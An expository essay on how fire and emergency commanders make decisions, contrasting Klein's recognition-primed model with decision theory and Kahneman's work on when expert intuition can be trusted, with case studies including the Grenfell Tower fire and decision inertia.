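Only the sixth challenge questions the theory as an account of rational choice. Many people would rather bet on either player in a tennis match between two players they know well than on either player in a match between strangers, even if they think both matches are evenly balanced. The usual theory treats even chances the same, however little the person knows. Cohen thought that people who lack the knowledge to settle on a single probability may reasonably use another rule, such as choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Under that rule, a commander in the invented house fire who could say only that the chance of a weak floor was between 10% and 40% would check the floor first. That is sensible advice, though a decision theorist who settled on any figure below 25% would disagree.

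Cohen thought experts could reasonably explain away a piece of conflicting evidence, but that they were mistaken to keep doing so without noticing how much doubt had built up. This standard is stricter than it first appears. A reviewer could use it to criticize General Hod, although Cohen himself thought Hod's conclusion might have been justified by what Hod knew.

### The reply from the laboratory

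The book's editors gave Michael Doherty, a laboratory psychologist who had taught decision theory for about 20 years, a chapter to respond. His most serious complaint was that naturalistic decision making "is simply silent on what constitutes an error". A researcher who uses decision theory can compare a choice with the best one under the theory, and one who studies forecasts can check them against events. Doherty asked how a naturalistic researcher would know whether a fire commander had made a good decision. Cohen's account of error partly answers this question, but someone still has to judge how much doubt is too much.

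Doherty also disputed the claim that people's decisions are generally adequate, citing Pearl Harbor, Vietnam, drunk drivers and people on flood plains who do not buy insurance. A list of examples, whether of disasters or rescues, can't establish how often people decide well. But the burden of proof was on the researchers who had called people's performance adequate, and they had not measured it.

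He also thought the critics were testing the two sides unequally. Decision theory describes perfect consistency, so a single departure is enough to refute it as a description, while a naturalistic model gains support whenever the results are better than chance. Klein's interviews, for example, count in favour of the RPD model although officers deliberated over 12% of their decisions, but nobody would accept decision theory as a description if 12% of choices broke its rules. The point is fair, but it helps the theory only as a description, which few of its defenders still consider it to be.

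Doherty gave little weight to commanders' reports that they had considered only one option, because they might have weighed others without being aware of it. Fox and colleagues later found another reason for caution. They built several kinds of computer model of people doing complex decision tasks, and the models could reproduce behaviour about equally well. They suspect that some rival theories may be impossible to tell apart by modelling behaviour, and that what a person knows matters more than the mechanism.

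Doherty agreed that decision analysis would not suit a fire commander at work, but he recommended it for planning, such as choosing where to build a fire station. He admitted that he did not know whether it improved decisions even there, or how to find out. The main evidence was that clients were satisfied, which he compared to the evidence for psychoanalysis. In the book's final chapter, Klein and David Woods conceded in turn that the naturalistic models were not easily testable and rested on a limited body of research.

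### Four yardsticks and one rescue

In 2009, Kahneman and Klein compared the standards of the two traditions. They explain that naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by peer judgement. If colleagues agree that a fire would have spread less under one captain than it did under another, the first captain counts as the expert, provided there is evidence that their agreement reflects real success. Researchers on heuristics and biases prefer to compare experts with a statistical model given the same information. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a model of each clinician's judgements, and almost every model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because the clinicians had the right idea but applied it inconsistently.

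People also judge decisions by their outcome, or by whether the person used the available time and information well. These four standards can lead to different judgments of the same decision, as in the overpass rescue described earlier. The ladder belt was too big for the woman, but a crew on a ladder caught her. The commander thought of a better method, using a rope, only afterwards.

| Yardstick | Judgement on the choice of the belt |
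|---|---|
| Outcome | Good, because the woman survived |
| Best available peers | Probably acceptable, because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool |
| Best model with the same information | Good if the list of options includes only the harness, the strap and the belt, but poor if it includes the rope |
| Process, given what he knew | Mixed, because he had good reasons to reject the harness and the strap, but overlooked the size of the belt |

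The outcome is the least reliable of the four standards here. If the ladder crew had been a few feet to one side, the woman might have died even though the commander had made the same choice. Comparing him with his peers is fairer, but a whole profession can make the same mistake, as the statisticians did in 1969.

The commander's real problem was finding another option, and decision theory has no method for that. It ranks the options it is given, so it is a demanding standard only if somebody thinks of the rope. Fox and colleagues similarly criticise the classical approaches for starting from a set of predefined options, when much of the work lies in recognising that a decision is needed and finding the options. This weakness is easier to fix in a review, because the reviewers have days to add options.

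Judging the process seems the fairest way to assess the commander, since it does not depend on luck or on ideas that came later. It is also closest to decision theory, which Beach and Lipshitz note is about making decisions correctly, not making correct decisions. But the reviewer still has to decide what the commander could have noticed. The woman's build was in plain view and he knew what the belt was for, so he could in principle have avoided the mistake. It is much harder to say whether he could have avoided it in under a minute, with two firefighters struggling to hold her.

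### Which conclusion do the arguments support?

Beach and Lipshitz's argument can support three different conclusions. The first is that decision theory misdescribes what commanders do. The field evidence supports this well, though commanders may still weigh some options unconsciously. The second is that the theory is a poor method to use at the scene. The shortage of time supports this, as do the simulations in which shortcuts did as well. Decision theorists can accept it because they already treat calculation time as a drawback of a method. This second conclusion does not extend to planning before an emergency or to fires that burn for days.

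The third conclusion is that the theory is a false account of rational choice. Beach and Lipshitz did not claim this, and their evidence would not establish it. They compared the theory to Ptolemy's astronomy, which scholars kept repairing long after they should have given it up. Doherty answered that astronomers replaced Ptolemy's system with a theory that explained the same observations and more. Naturalistic researchers have a rival account of how people choose, but Klein's model does not include a rival account of what makes one choice better than another. The serious objections to expected utility come from puzzles such as Allais's lotteries and the tennis bets, which do not depend on interviews with fire officers.

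Expert practice could still bear on the third conclusion in one way. Cohen argued that people justify a standard by adjusting principles and practice to each other, so a theory loses some credibility if successful practitioners consistently reject its advice. Their rejection counts only if they understand the reasons for the advice and have had time to think. Some laboratory participants have rejected a rule in this way, keeping their original choices after hearing the argument for it. Officers' accounts of what they did in a minute at a fire are not evidence of that kind, and the commander on the overpass preferred the rope once he had time to reflect.

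## When can a commander's intuition be trusted?

The commander on the overpass thought of the rope too late to use it. He had only his first ideas to work with at the scene, so a fire service needs to know beforehand which officers' first ideas are likely to be good, and on which problems. Kahneman and Klein worked on this question for several years before publishing their 2009 paper. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career studying experts' successes and Kahneman had spent much of his studying errors.

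Kahneman had studied those errors with Amos Tversky, and together they founded the heuristics-and-biases tradition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as answering an easier question than the one asked. When people are told that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four and are asked to guess her university grades, most choose grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Another error is anchoring. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates than people who are first asked about $30,000, and they deny that the figure influenced them. A first radio message about "a small kitchen fire" could affect a commander in the same way. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general but a source of severe errors in some cases.

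### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein started from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back stored knowledge, which supplies the answer. If this is right, an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions.

The first condition is that the setting contains valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next or to how an action will turn out. Kahneman and Klein call this a high-validity environment. The expert need not be able to name the cues, just as a small child can recognise a dog without being able to say how. The second condition is that the person has had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee skill, because some people learn faster and go further than others.

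An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker has high validity because a skilled player can pick out the good bets, although many good bets lose. So a sound order that ends badly is not evidence that commanders cannot learn to give sound orders. The stock market has very low validity. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, traders would already have used it and the price would have changed.

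Kahneman and Klein judged the validity of firefighting and medicine to be "fairly high". They did not measure this, and argued only that a building about to collapse very probably gives early signs. They also admitted that validity can be hard to judge in advance. For example, Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term political forecasts for about 15 years before it was clear that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. It would be circular to infer valid cues from experts' success and then use those cues to explain the success. For fires, though, there is independent support for valid cues, because hot gas, water and timber behave in much the same way in every house. What an officer learns at one fire should therefore help at the next.

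Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings with misleading feedback "wicked environments." One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

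Emergency commanders can fall into the same trap. Suppose an officer judges that nobody inside a burning house could still be alive, and keeps the crew out. If the crew later goes in and finds a body, the officer seems to have been right, even if the person was alive when the engine arrived. An officer could make this mistake at ten fires and take each outcome as confirmation of the original judgment.

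### Confidence is a poor guide

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each of them and could predict how they would do in combat. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

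The illusion arises because confidence depends largely on how well a person's information fits together, not on how good it is. Several weak pieces of evidence that point the same way can make someone very sure. General Hod's certainty about the Libyan airliner fits this description, because his clues made a coherent story but none was strong evidence by itself.

Kahneman and Klein credited experts with the ability to notice when a situation is odd, as the captain did in the hot, quiet house. They distinguished this from judging whether one's own intuition is correct, which people do badly. An experienced officer's unease therefore deserves more weight than the same officer's confidence, because unease can come from comparing the scene with hundreds of others, while confidence may come only from having a coherent explanation of it.

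### Expert at what?

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions and found that experience produced skill in some but not in others. According to Kahneman and Klein, the good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, while the poor ones included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Skill was more common where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good, and the thing being judged did not change. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) used these differences to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people working in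 static fields such as physics.

Fire commanders are on neither list. Fire obeys physical laws, which is an advantage in their work, but it also keeps changing, which makes the work harder.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein called this "fractionated expertise" and thought it was the norm. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) similarly argues that expertise should be assessed task by task rather than by general traits.

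Klein worried about people who do the same job throughout their careers but sometimes meet an unfamiliar case, such as an officer used to house fires who is sent to a burning battery store. Kahneman worried about people who use their knowledge for a purpose it does not suit. For example, an officer who reads smoke well may feel equally able to predict what a frightened crowd will do, and years of success with smoke will make the prediction sound authoritative. Kahneman's danger is probably harder to spot, because officers can see when a building is unfamiliar.

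### The neonatal nurses

The best-known support for skilled intuition outside the fire service comes from a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. They interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could pick out infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did this. The researchers took them through particular cases in detail, much as Klein had done with fire officers, and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in nursing or medical books, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a guide for new staff.

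This is impressive, but nurses at a second hospital confirmed the signs only by agreeing about them. Their agreement shows that the knowledge is shared, but it doesn't measure how often the signs are right. A similar check was planned under the grant that Grantome, a database of funded projects, links to the study. Experienced and novice nurses would judge whether the results were valid. A stricter test would record each suspicion before the blood result and count the hits, misses and false alarms.

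False alarms matter because interviews tend to miss them. Suppose five of 100 infants have an infection, and a nurse suspects it in 20, including all five. Fifteen of her 20 suspicions were wrong. But if a researcher asks her to describe a time when she spotted an infection early, she will describe one of the five, and her account will sound like that of a nurse who is nearly always right.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, partly addressed this problem in a related study. The study was about necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel and kills 20–40% of the infants who get it. Militello, who worked for Klein's company, interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five with one to three years in intensive care. Each nurse described a case in which she had suspected the disease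 and been right. The interviewer then asked for one in which she had suspected it and been wrong, and one in which she had missed the signs.

The early signs are ambiguous, because most infants in intensive care show some of them, so experienced nurses looked for combinations. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling abdomen, made a nurse suspicious enough to watch for more. Two or more gut signs along with signs of infection, such as a change of colour, usually led her to tell a doctor. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the infant needed attention at once. Part of the nurses' intuition could therefore be written down as a rule that a newcomer might follow.

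Militello also found few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, which surprised her. She suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the skill, which would help anyone who wants to train nurses or fire officers quickly. But the second group had only five nurses, so the study could easily have missed a difference, and it did not measure whether either group's suspicions were accurate. The experts may also have seen faint changes of colour sooner, which an interview would not reveal.

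Later research has mostly relied on clinicians' reports. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, found 11 papers in which senior nurses described sensing that a patient was getting worse, sometimes while the vital signs were still normal. These are the nurses' own perceptions, and Kahneman and Klein advise against relying on people's confidence in their intuitions. The nurse studies make a strong case that valid early signs exist, but they don't show how accurately a nurse who relies on those signs will judge the next infant.

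### Hammond's continuum

The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond had earlier approached the problem by looking at the task instead of the expert. Hammond (1980), in *The Integration of Research in Judgment and Decision Theory*, rejected the usual split between intuition and analysis. His cognitive continuum theory places them at the two ends of a scale, with most thinking in between, in a mixture he called "quasi-rationality", or common sense. Tasks lie on a matching scale according to the kind of thinking they tend to produce. Failure moves a person's thinking along the scale over time. The officer at the plastics factory, for example, began with a quick reading of the smoke and reasoned more carefully once it failed to change colour.

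Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, listed the features that push a task towards one end or the other. These are the ones most relevant to an emergency:

| Feature of the task | Favours intuition | Favours analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | More than five | Few |
| How they appear | All at once | One after another |
| How people measure them | By eye, ear or touch | With instruments |
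| Overlap between cues | High | Low |
| A known principle for combining them | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the right answer | High | Low |

A commander looking at a burning house takes in the colour of the smoke, the heat, the noise and the state of the roof all at once, without a formula for combining them. Calculating how much foam is needed to cover a tank of known size is the opposite kind of task, because it uses a few exact numbers and a formula.

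Hammond and colleagues tested the theory on highway experts, who made three kinds of judgement about roads, including their safety and appearance. The researchers displayed each task in three ways, which gave nine conditions. They scored how strongly each condition should favour intuition and how intuitively each expert actually thought. The experts generally thought more intuitively in conditions that favoured intuition. Intuitive and mixed thinking were often more accurate than analysis, and accuracy depended partly on how well the thinking matched the task.

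The researchers scored the experts' answers against facts about the roads rather than against a formal model. They argued that a comparison with a model can never show intuition to be better, because the model's answer counts as perfect by definition. Scoring against facts is a fairer test than most of those in the previous section. However, judging roads is very different from commanding at a fire, and how well the experts' thinking matched the task explained only part of their accuracy.

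Hammond's theory and Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are easy to confuse, because both relate intuition to the task. Hammond's theory predicts which kind of thinking a task will prompt, and that people do better when they use it. The two conditions concern whether the resulting intuition is likely to be right. The approaches conflict when a task is very uncertain because its cues are weak. Hammond's theory predicts that such a task will push people towards intuition, and they may feel confident in it. Kahneman and Klein would trust intuition least here, and would expect a simple statistical rule to do better.

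*Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*, a later paper, narrows the gap by including high familiarity among the features of an intuitive task, which comes close to requiring a chance to learn. With that addition, Hammond's list is a useful guide to when an experienced officer should rely on an overall impression. The original list applies equally well to a recruit, who also sees smoke, heat and noise all at once but does not know what they mean.

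### Reading a house fire

An ordinary house fire meets the first condition well, and it probably fits Hammond's description of an intuitive task better than any other emergency does. An officer can make a guess about the fire and quickly learn whether it was right, several times in one incident. For example, the officer can soon tell from the smoke whether the water has reached the seat of the fire, and a crew upstairs can report within minutes that the fire has already passed them.

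Officers get much worse feedback on their choice of action. If a crew searches the bedrooms first and finds nobody, the officer does not learn what would have happened if the crew had attacked the fire first. Dangerous habits may go years without causing an accident. Suppose an officer keeps sending crews onto hot floors that each have a one-in-20 chance of collapsing. After ten such fires, there is a 60% chance that no floor has collapsed, and the officer will have wrongly learned that these floors are safe. An experienced officer's sense of where the fire is therefore deserves more trust than their sense of how much risk is acceptable.

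The second condition is harder to meet than it used to be. Many of the long-serving American officers whom Klein interviewed in 1985 had learned the job in the 1960s and 1970s, and building fires have since become much less common in Britain and the United States. Cohen-Hatton's team filmed 33 incidents in Britain, of which only 11 were both urgent and high-risk, and some of those may not have been fires. Most of the 23 commanders in the study did not face an urgent, high-risk incident while being filmed.

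Twenty years of service today may thus include far fewer serious fires than they did for Klein's officers. Nobody knows how many fires an officer needs to develop reliable intuition. Chess masters are thought to need about 10,000 hours of practice, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats from far fewer than a thousand examples. Learning to read smoke presumably falls somewhere in between. Kahneman and Klein also counted imagining and discussing fires as practice, though neither gives officers feedback from a real building.

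Hospitals have a similar problem. In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) report that shorter working hours have given trainee doctors fewer chances to manage critically ill patients. They interviewed 14 physicians about sepsis to design simulated cases. In *Addressing the Humans in the Delivery Room*, Schwarz, Schwaberger and colleagues (2025) worry that the complexity of care may be too much for less experienced staff in hospitals that see perhaps less than one critical newborn a month. A part-time fire station in a quiet district may have the same problem.

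### Three harder cases

Kahneman and Klein's example of a missing chance to learn is a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding of the structural supports has unexpectedly been damaged. This happened in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Heat weakens steel in a regular way, so the cues are valid in principle, but almost no commander has seen such a building burn and learned how long it stands. Experience may even do harm, because an officer who has attended many high-rise fires, all in buildings that stayed up, has learned to expect the next one to stay up too. The damage is hidden inside the structure, so officers on the street may see no sign that the usual pattern no longer holds.

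Intuition is unreliable in a rare chemical release for a similar reason. The chemical behaves predictably, but the incident commander may meet it only once in a career. The cues may be undetectable without instruments, and feedback can be slow. At the chemical plant described earlier, the commander found out only later that his runoff had seeped into the building next door. In this case, however, other people have the knowledge the commander lacks. Kahneman and Klein observed that engineers and weather forecasters tend to know where their competence ends and whom to ask. At the pumping-station fire, the consultants recognised at once what the local chiefs could not. A specialist's first idea about the chemical might therefore deserve a lot of trust, even though the commander's deserves little.

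Predicting how a siege will end is harder still, because the first condition is not met either. A police commander has to forecast what one particular person will do over hours or days, in response to other people's actions. Each siege is different, and few officers attend many. If police storm the building because they expect the hostages to be killed, nobody finds out whether the hostage-taker would have surrendered. Yet the task has several features that, in Hammond's scheme, lead people to rely on intuition, including many overlapping cues and no formula for combining them.

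Even within negotiation, expertise may be fractionated, so that a negotiator is skilled at some judgements but not others. Anyone can hear tension in a familiar voice on the telephone, and a negotiator who has been talking to someone for three hours may well be able to tell that the person is calmer than before. The negotiator will find out within minutes whether that judgement was right. But skill at judging someone's present state gives little reason to believe a prediction that they will come out by morning.

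The remedy also differs between these cases. When valid cues exist but the commander has not learned them, the commander can ask someone who has, or a service can provide the practice. When the cues are too weak to support a forecast, a more experienced forecaster will not help much, and the commander needs a plan that works whether or not the person comes out.

### What remained in dispute

Kahneman and Klein said their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts embarrassed, while Klein enjoyed hearing about bureaucratic procedures that failed. They also had different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong, a factual question they could not settle in their paper.

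Kahneman and Klein disagreed on more practical points in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, a business journal. Kahneman distrusted intuition about unique or nearly unique problems more than Klein did. He wanted to postpone intuition for as long as possible while collecting information, but Klein feared that techniques for preventing errors could also prevent insights. Klein liked checklists for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, while Kahneman thought they were needed most where validity is low, to limit overconfidence. Kahneman's advice to postpone intuition seems better for a siege that lasts two days, since the commander has time to wait, but it offers little help to someone at the door of a burning house.

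On urgent decisions, Klein and Kahneman took almost the opposite positions from those their reputations suggest. Klein said that "you should never trust your gut" without deliberately checking what it tells you. Kahneman said that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition. These statements are compatible, because an intuition can be unreliable even when there is no alternative to it. A commander may have to act on a first idea that meets neither condition, and should then watch closely for signs that it is wrong.

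Researchers still disagree about how to describe the thinking involved. Kahneman and Klein divided it into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Okoli and Ogwu, in *Untangling the Mystery of Intuitive-Analytic Interactions in Crisis Response Operations*, found support for this kind of theory in the case of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River, while Hammond would have placed the same thinking somewhere on his scale between intuition and analysis. Either way, an officer who has an idea and then imagines carrying it out is mixing the two kinds of thinking, so the disagreement matters little for deciding whom to trust.

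A more serious challenge is deciding who counts as an expert. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, agree that people need a predictable task and accurate, immediate feedback, but they also require that experts repeatedly outperform others. They warn against picking experts by reputation and then treating the way they reason as the mark of expertise. That warning applies to Klein's interviews with fire officers and Militello's with nurses. A fire service can use the first two conditions to identify where skill is possible, but to find out which officers have it, the service would have to record their predictions of what a fire will do next and check them afterwards.

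## What happens when the emergency is unfamiliar or every option is bad?

An officer whose predictions about house fires usually come true will eventually meet an emergency unlike the ones they learned from. They may mistake it for a familiar kind, keep to a sensible initial plan after the signs have changed, or understand what is happening but not choose because every option looks bad. All three failures can look like hesitation from outside, because the right order comes late or never. But an officer who has misread the situation needs better information, while one who cannot choose between two bad options may already have all the information there is.

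The fire at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017 involved a misreading and then a plan that outlived the evidence for it.

### What the commanders at Grenfell Tower saw

Early on 14 June 2017, an electrical fault in a fridge-freezer started a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen of Grenfell Tower, a 67-metre tower block. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019), 297 people were in the building. The usually cited death toll of 72 includes a stillborn child and a resident who died seven months later.

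The fire brigade's advice to residents of such blocks was to "stay put" in their flats unless the fire reached them. This advice assumes that compartmentation works: the walls, floors and doors around each flat hold a fire in while firefighters put it out. If so, most people are safer at home than on the stairs. At Grenfell, a recent refurbishment had covered the concrete in panels with a core of polyethylene, which burns easily, and the flames climbed the outside and broke back in through the windows.

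| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00.54 | A resident reports the kitchen fire |
| 00.59 | The first firefighters arrive |
| 01.09 | The fire gets into the cladding |
| 01.14 | A crew enters the kitchen |
| 01.27 | Flames reach the roof |
| 01.31 | The incident commander asks for 25 fire engines |
| 01.50 | He hands over command; 168 people have left the building |
| 02.35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave |
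| 02.44 | Assistant Commissioner Andrew Roe takes command |
| 02.47 | Roe withdraws the "stay put" advice |

The first commander, Michael Dowden, was a relatively junior officer with 14 years' experience. He thought he was dealing with a routine kitchen fire, and the Inquiry did not blame him for that. The resident had told him that the fridge was alight, and the crew found it burning and put it out. But he did not know that the building's cladding could burn, and nobody had told the brigade. The brigade's record of the tower gave the wrong number of floors, had no floor plans, and left the space for a contingency plan blank. Some senior officers knew of cladding fires abroad, but the brigade had not passed this knowledge on to Dowden.

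Under the RPD model, a commander discovers a misreading when events contradict expectations. At Grenfell this happened within minutes. Firefighters in the kitchen aimed water at the flames outside the window but could not stop them, and the fire went from the fourth floor to the top in under 20 minutes. Dowden noticed, and raised his request from six engines soon after 01.10 to 25 by 01.31. He described the sight of residents coming out with smoke inhalation as "a big change", and said that he "felt helpless" at about 01.27. The commander in the apartment fire described in the first section changed his goal and his plan as soon as he saw smoke at the eaves, but Dowden kept his plan and went on treating Grenfell as a fire to put out, only a much bigger one.

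Other people in the brigade had information that might have changed Dowden's mind. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the control room had taken 37 emergency calls from the tower by 01.50. In about 20 of them, the caller reported being trapped or the operator had to stay on the line. There had been four such calls at Lakanal House, a London tower-block fire that killed six people in 2009. The Grenfell calls came from as high as the 23rd floor and from several corners of the building, so no part of it was clearly safe. Nobody told Dowden this, and he did not ask. He had put another officer in charge of responding to the calls, so the information had to pass through one more person to reach him.

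Later officers explained the evidence away. One thought the callers were panicking about smoke from open windows. At about 01.49 a firefighter told an ambulance officer that the fire was "not as bad as it looks" and had not got inside. Each explanation was possible by itself, but by Cohen's test from the debate about rationality, an officer should have noticed how many of them the plan now depended on.

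### Why the plan lasted

The Inquiry concluded that the commander should have decided to evacuate between 01.30 and 01.50, and that this would probably have saved lives. Roe withdrew the advice three minutes after he took over. Being new to the incident may not fully explain his decision, because two earlier newcomers had also taken command and left the advice in place. The first was in command for only a few minutes. The second, a senior officer, was in command for about three-quarters of an hour and concentrated on setting up a command structure without finding out what was happening inside.

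The Inquiry thought poor training was a better explanation. The brigade had not taught its incident commanders about the dangers of combustible cladding, how to recognise that a building needed evacuating, or how to organise an evacuation. National guidance required contingency plans, but Grenfell had none. "Stay put" had become "an article of faith", and officers found departing from it almost unthinkable. London's fire commissioner asked in her written evidence, "how do you get them all out?", and one of Dowden's successors told the Inquiry that he considered a full evacuation practically impossible.

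This is a harder problem than a simple misreading. A commander who sees an action failing normally tries the next most typical one, but these officers had no other action to try, so it is not surprising that they kept to the failing plan.

The Inquiry attributed Dowden's mistakes to poor training, not incompetence, partly because more experienced officers saw the same fire and none of them told him to evacuate. That is a good reason not to blame him, but it also shows the weakness of judging a commander by his peers, because they missed the same thing he did.

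Whether an evacuation would have worked is disputed. The building had no general alarm or public address system. At 01.50 Dowden had about 114 firefighters, but only ten had breathing apparatus designed for long periods in smoke, and many of the lobbies between the flats and the stairs were already smoky. The Inquiry answered that the stairs stayed largely clear until about 01.50, that crews could have knocked on doors, and that the control room could have rung some callers back. The Fire Brigades Union (FBU, 2020) objected that the Inquiry had mostly overlooked its own experts' evidence of early smoke. The chairman acknowledged that he had no expert evidence to guide his view on evacuation. Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* quotes an expert report to the Inquiry whose author was unclear why the stay-put advice had lasted from 01.40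 to 02.47, but accepted that the decision was not easy. The evidence that the advice lasted too long is strong, but nobody can say how many lives an earlier evacuation order would have saved.

Dowden had no time for a decision tree, but a simpler analysis might have helped, because he had about 20 minutes and only two strategies to compare. Staying put is the better advice only while the flats are less dangerous than the way out. Of the 129 people still inside at 01.50, 59 escaped later and 70 died. These figures include people who died trying to leave, so they do not measure the risk of staying, but they suggest that an evacuation could have been very dangerous and still have been the better choice. Dowden could not have known these figures, but he could have taken a minute to ask where the calls were coming from, and the answer would have undermined the assumption behind the advice to stay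 put.

Even so, people can compare two options quickly only if they have already thought of both, and using expected-utility theory would not have made anyone think of evacuation. Analysis would have been most useful before the fire, when the brigade had time to work out which signs mean that staying has become more dangerous than leaving.

### The guidance change of April 2026

In its second report, the Inquiry raised a different risk, that firefighters may depart from their instructions on their own initiative. It recommended that the NFCC consider whether and when to discourage this, and provide training. The NFCC replied on 16 April 2026 with *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026), which announces a new hazard and control measure in the guidance on incident command. The NFCC acknowledges that firefighters who are not in command may have to make complex decisions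 under moral and time pressure, often with incomplete information.

The change does not address the main failure at Grenfell, because the people who kept to the plan too long were commanders. It could work against the remedy if services apply it crudely. At about 01.40, while the official advice was still to stay put, a firefighter was using a loudhailer to tell residents to leave. A rule that discourages independent action prevents some dangerous mistakes, but when the plan is wrong, it also discourages people who have noticed from acting on what they know.

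### An unfamiliar emergency with familiar parts

A commander can know what to do in an emergency that is new to him. On 22 July 2011, a terrorist exploded a car bomb in the government district of Oslo. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making* reports that the ambulance and medical commanders made most of their critical decisions in the first 30 minutes, before they knew how many people were hurt or whether there was a second bomb. For the first few minutes, they did not know exactly where the explosion had been. The ambulance commander asked nearby hospitals to mobilise before he had seen a patient, although hospitals normally made that decision themselves.

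The ambulance service had no plan for that bomb, but it had routines for any incident with many casualties, such as choosing a safe place to gather ambulances and treat people. The commanders could also undo most of their early decisions, unlike a decision that keeps people in a burning tower for an extra hour. They had expected many severely injured people inside the buildings but found few, so after 78 minutes they decided that they had enough ambulances, and they later released most of them.

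Staff who had worked in war-like conditions or disaster relief still found it easier to make sense of the scene, as did a couple who had taken courses and read widely about large incidents. Those without such preparation struggled to understand what was happening and were warier of entering the area. This suggests that people can learn some patterns without living through them, although the evidence is eight interviews about one incident, and one of the two researchers had been the medical commander.

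### Decision inertia

The officers at Grenfell mostly did not consider evacuation, but other commanders consider their options at length and still do not act. In *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, the psychologists Power and Alison (2019) call this decision inertia. Decision makers loop between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them, and they continue "in the absence of any further useful information" until the chance to act has gone.

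Inertia therefore differs from putting a decision off. Brandon May and co-workers, who studied inertia in extended reality in 2025, stress that it takes considerable mental effort, whereas avoiding a decision means delaying or ignoring it, so a commander suffering from inertia may look extremely busy.

*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) examines how decisions stalled in a two-day simulated disaster involving 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. The researchers analysed the messages participants sent and asked experts to identify the turning points in the exercise. Agencies shared less with each other when a decision had no time limit, involved several agencies and lacked an agreed overall goal. They turned inwards and sought information they did not need, and decisions stalled.

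Although the Oslo and Grenfell commanders faced obvious deadlines, the finding about time limits may still apply to them, because a deadline can be real without anyone stating it. No one at Grenfell announced that the stairs would start to fill with smoke after about 01.50. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, suggested in its account of the exercise that services could set artificial deadlines or make unstated ones explicit.

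The proposed cause is fear of consequences. For *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences* (2017), Power and Alison interviewed 31 British commanders (15 from the fire service, 12 from the police and four from the ambulance service) about what made decisions difficult. They argue that people become so sensitive to the possible consequences of each option that they keep going over them. A similar explanation in The Psychologist is that people expect to regret a bad choice and so put off choosing.

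That is plausible, but neither study tests it well. In the exercise, agencies may have delayed because they were waiting for each other, even if no individual was afraid. In the interviews, commanders had to recall their reasons, and someone who froze may prefer to remember agonising over a dilemma. Power and Alison call their hypotheses tentative.

It is also hard for an observer to tell when deliberation has become redundant. In the burning-house example, more thought is useless once nothing the commander could learn would change the choice, but the commander does not know what the next radio message will contain. An observer who knows that no useful message came should therefore ask whether the commander had good reason to expect one.

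*How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (University of Liverpool, 2019) uses Grenfell as an example of the inertia that Power and Alison study. It describes how officers took too long to realise that the fire was out of control and change their instructions, and it attributes such delays to redundant deliberation. The Inquiry's evidence does not fit this explanation well. The Inquiry doubted that Dowden ever had a full evacuation in mind, and nobody can deliberate for too long about an option they have not thought of. Inertia might explain a delay by an officer who had considered evacuation and feared sending people into the smoke, but the Inquiry's account of the early commanders shows little sign of this. This matters in practice because a deadline for deciding would not have helped officers who did not know they had a choice.

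### Does the RPD model cover the least bad choice?

Alison and colleagues regard their work as part of naturalistic decision making, but the RPD model is not much help with the choices they study. When every option is bad, each one fails in mental simulation, and the commander runs out of actions to try. The model has no step for going back to the option that failed least. Satisficing does not help either, because no option is good enough.

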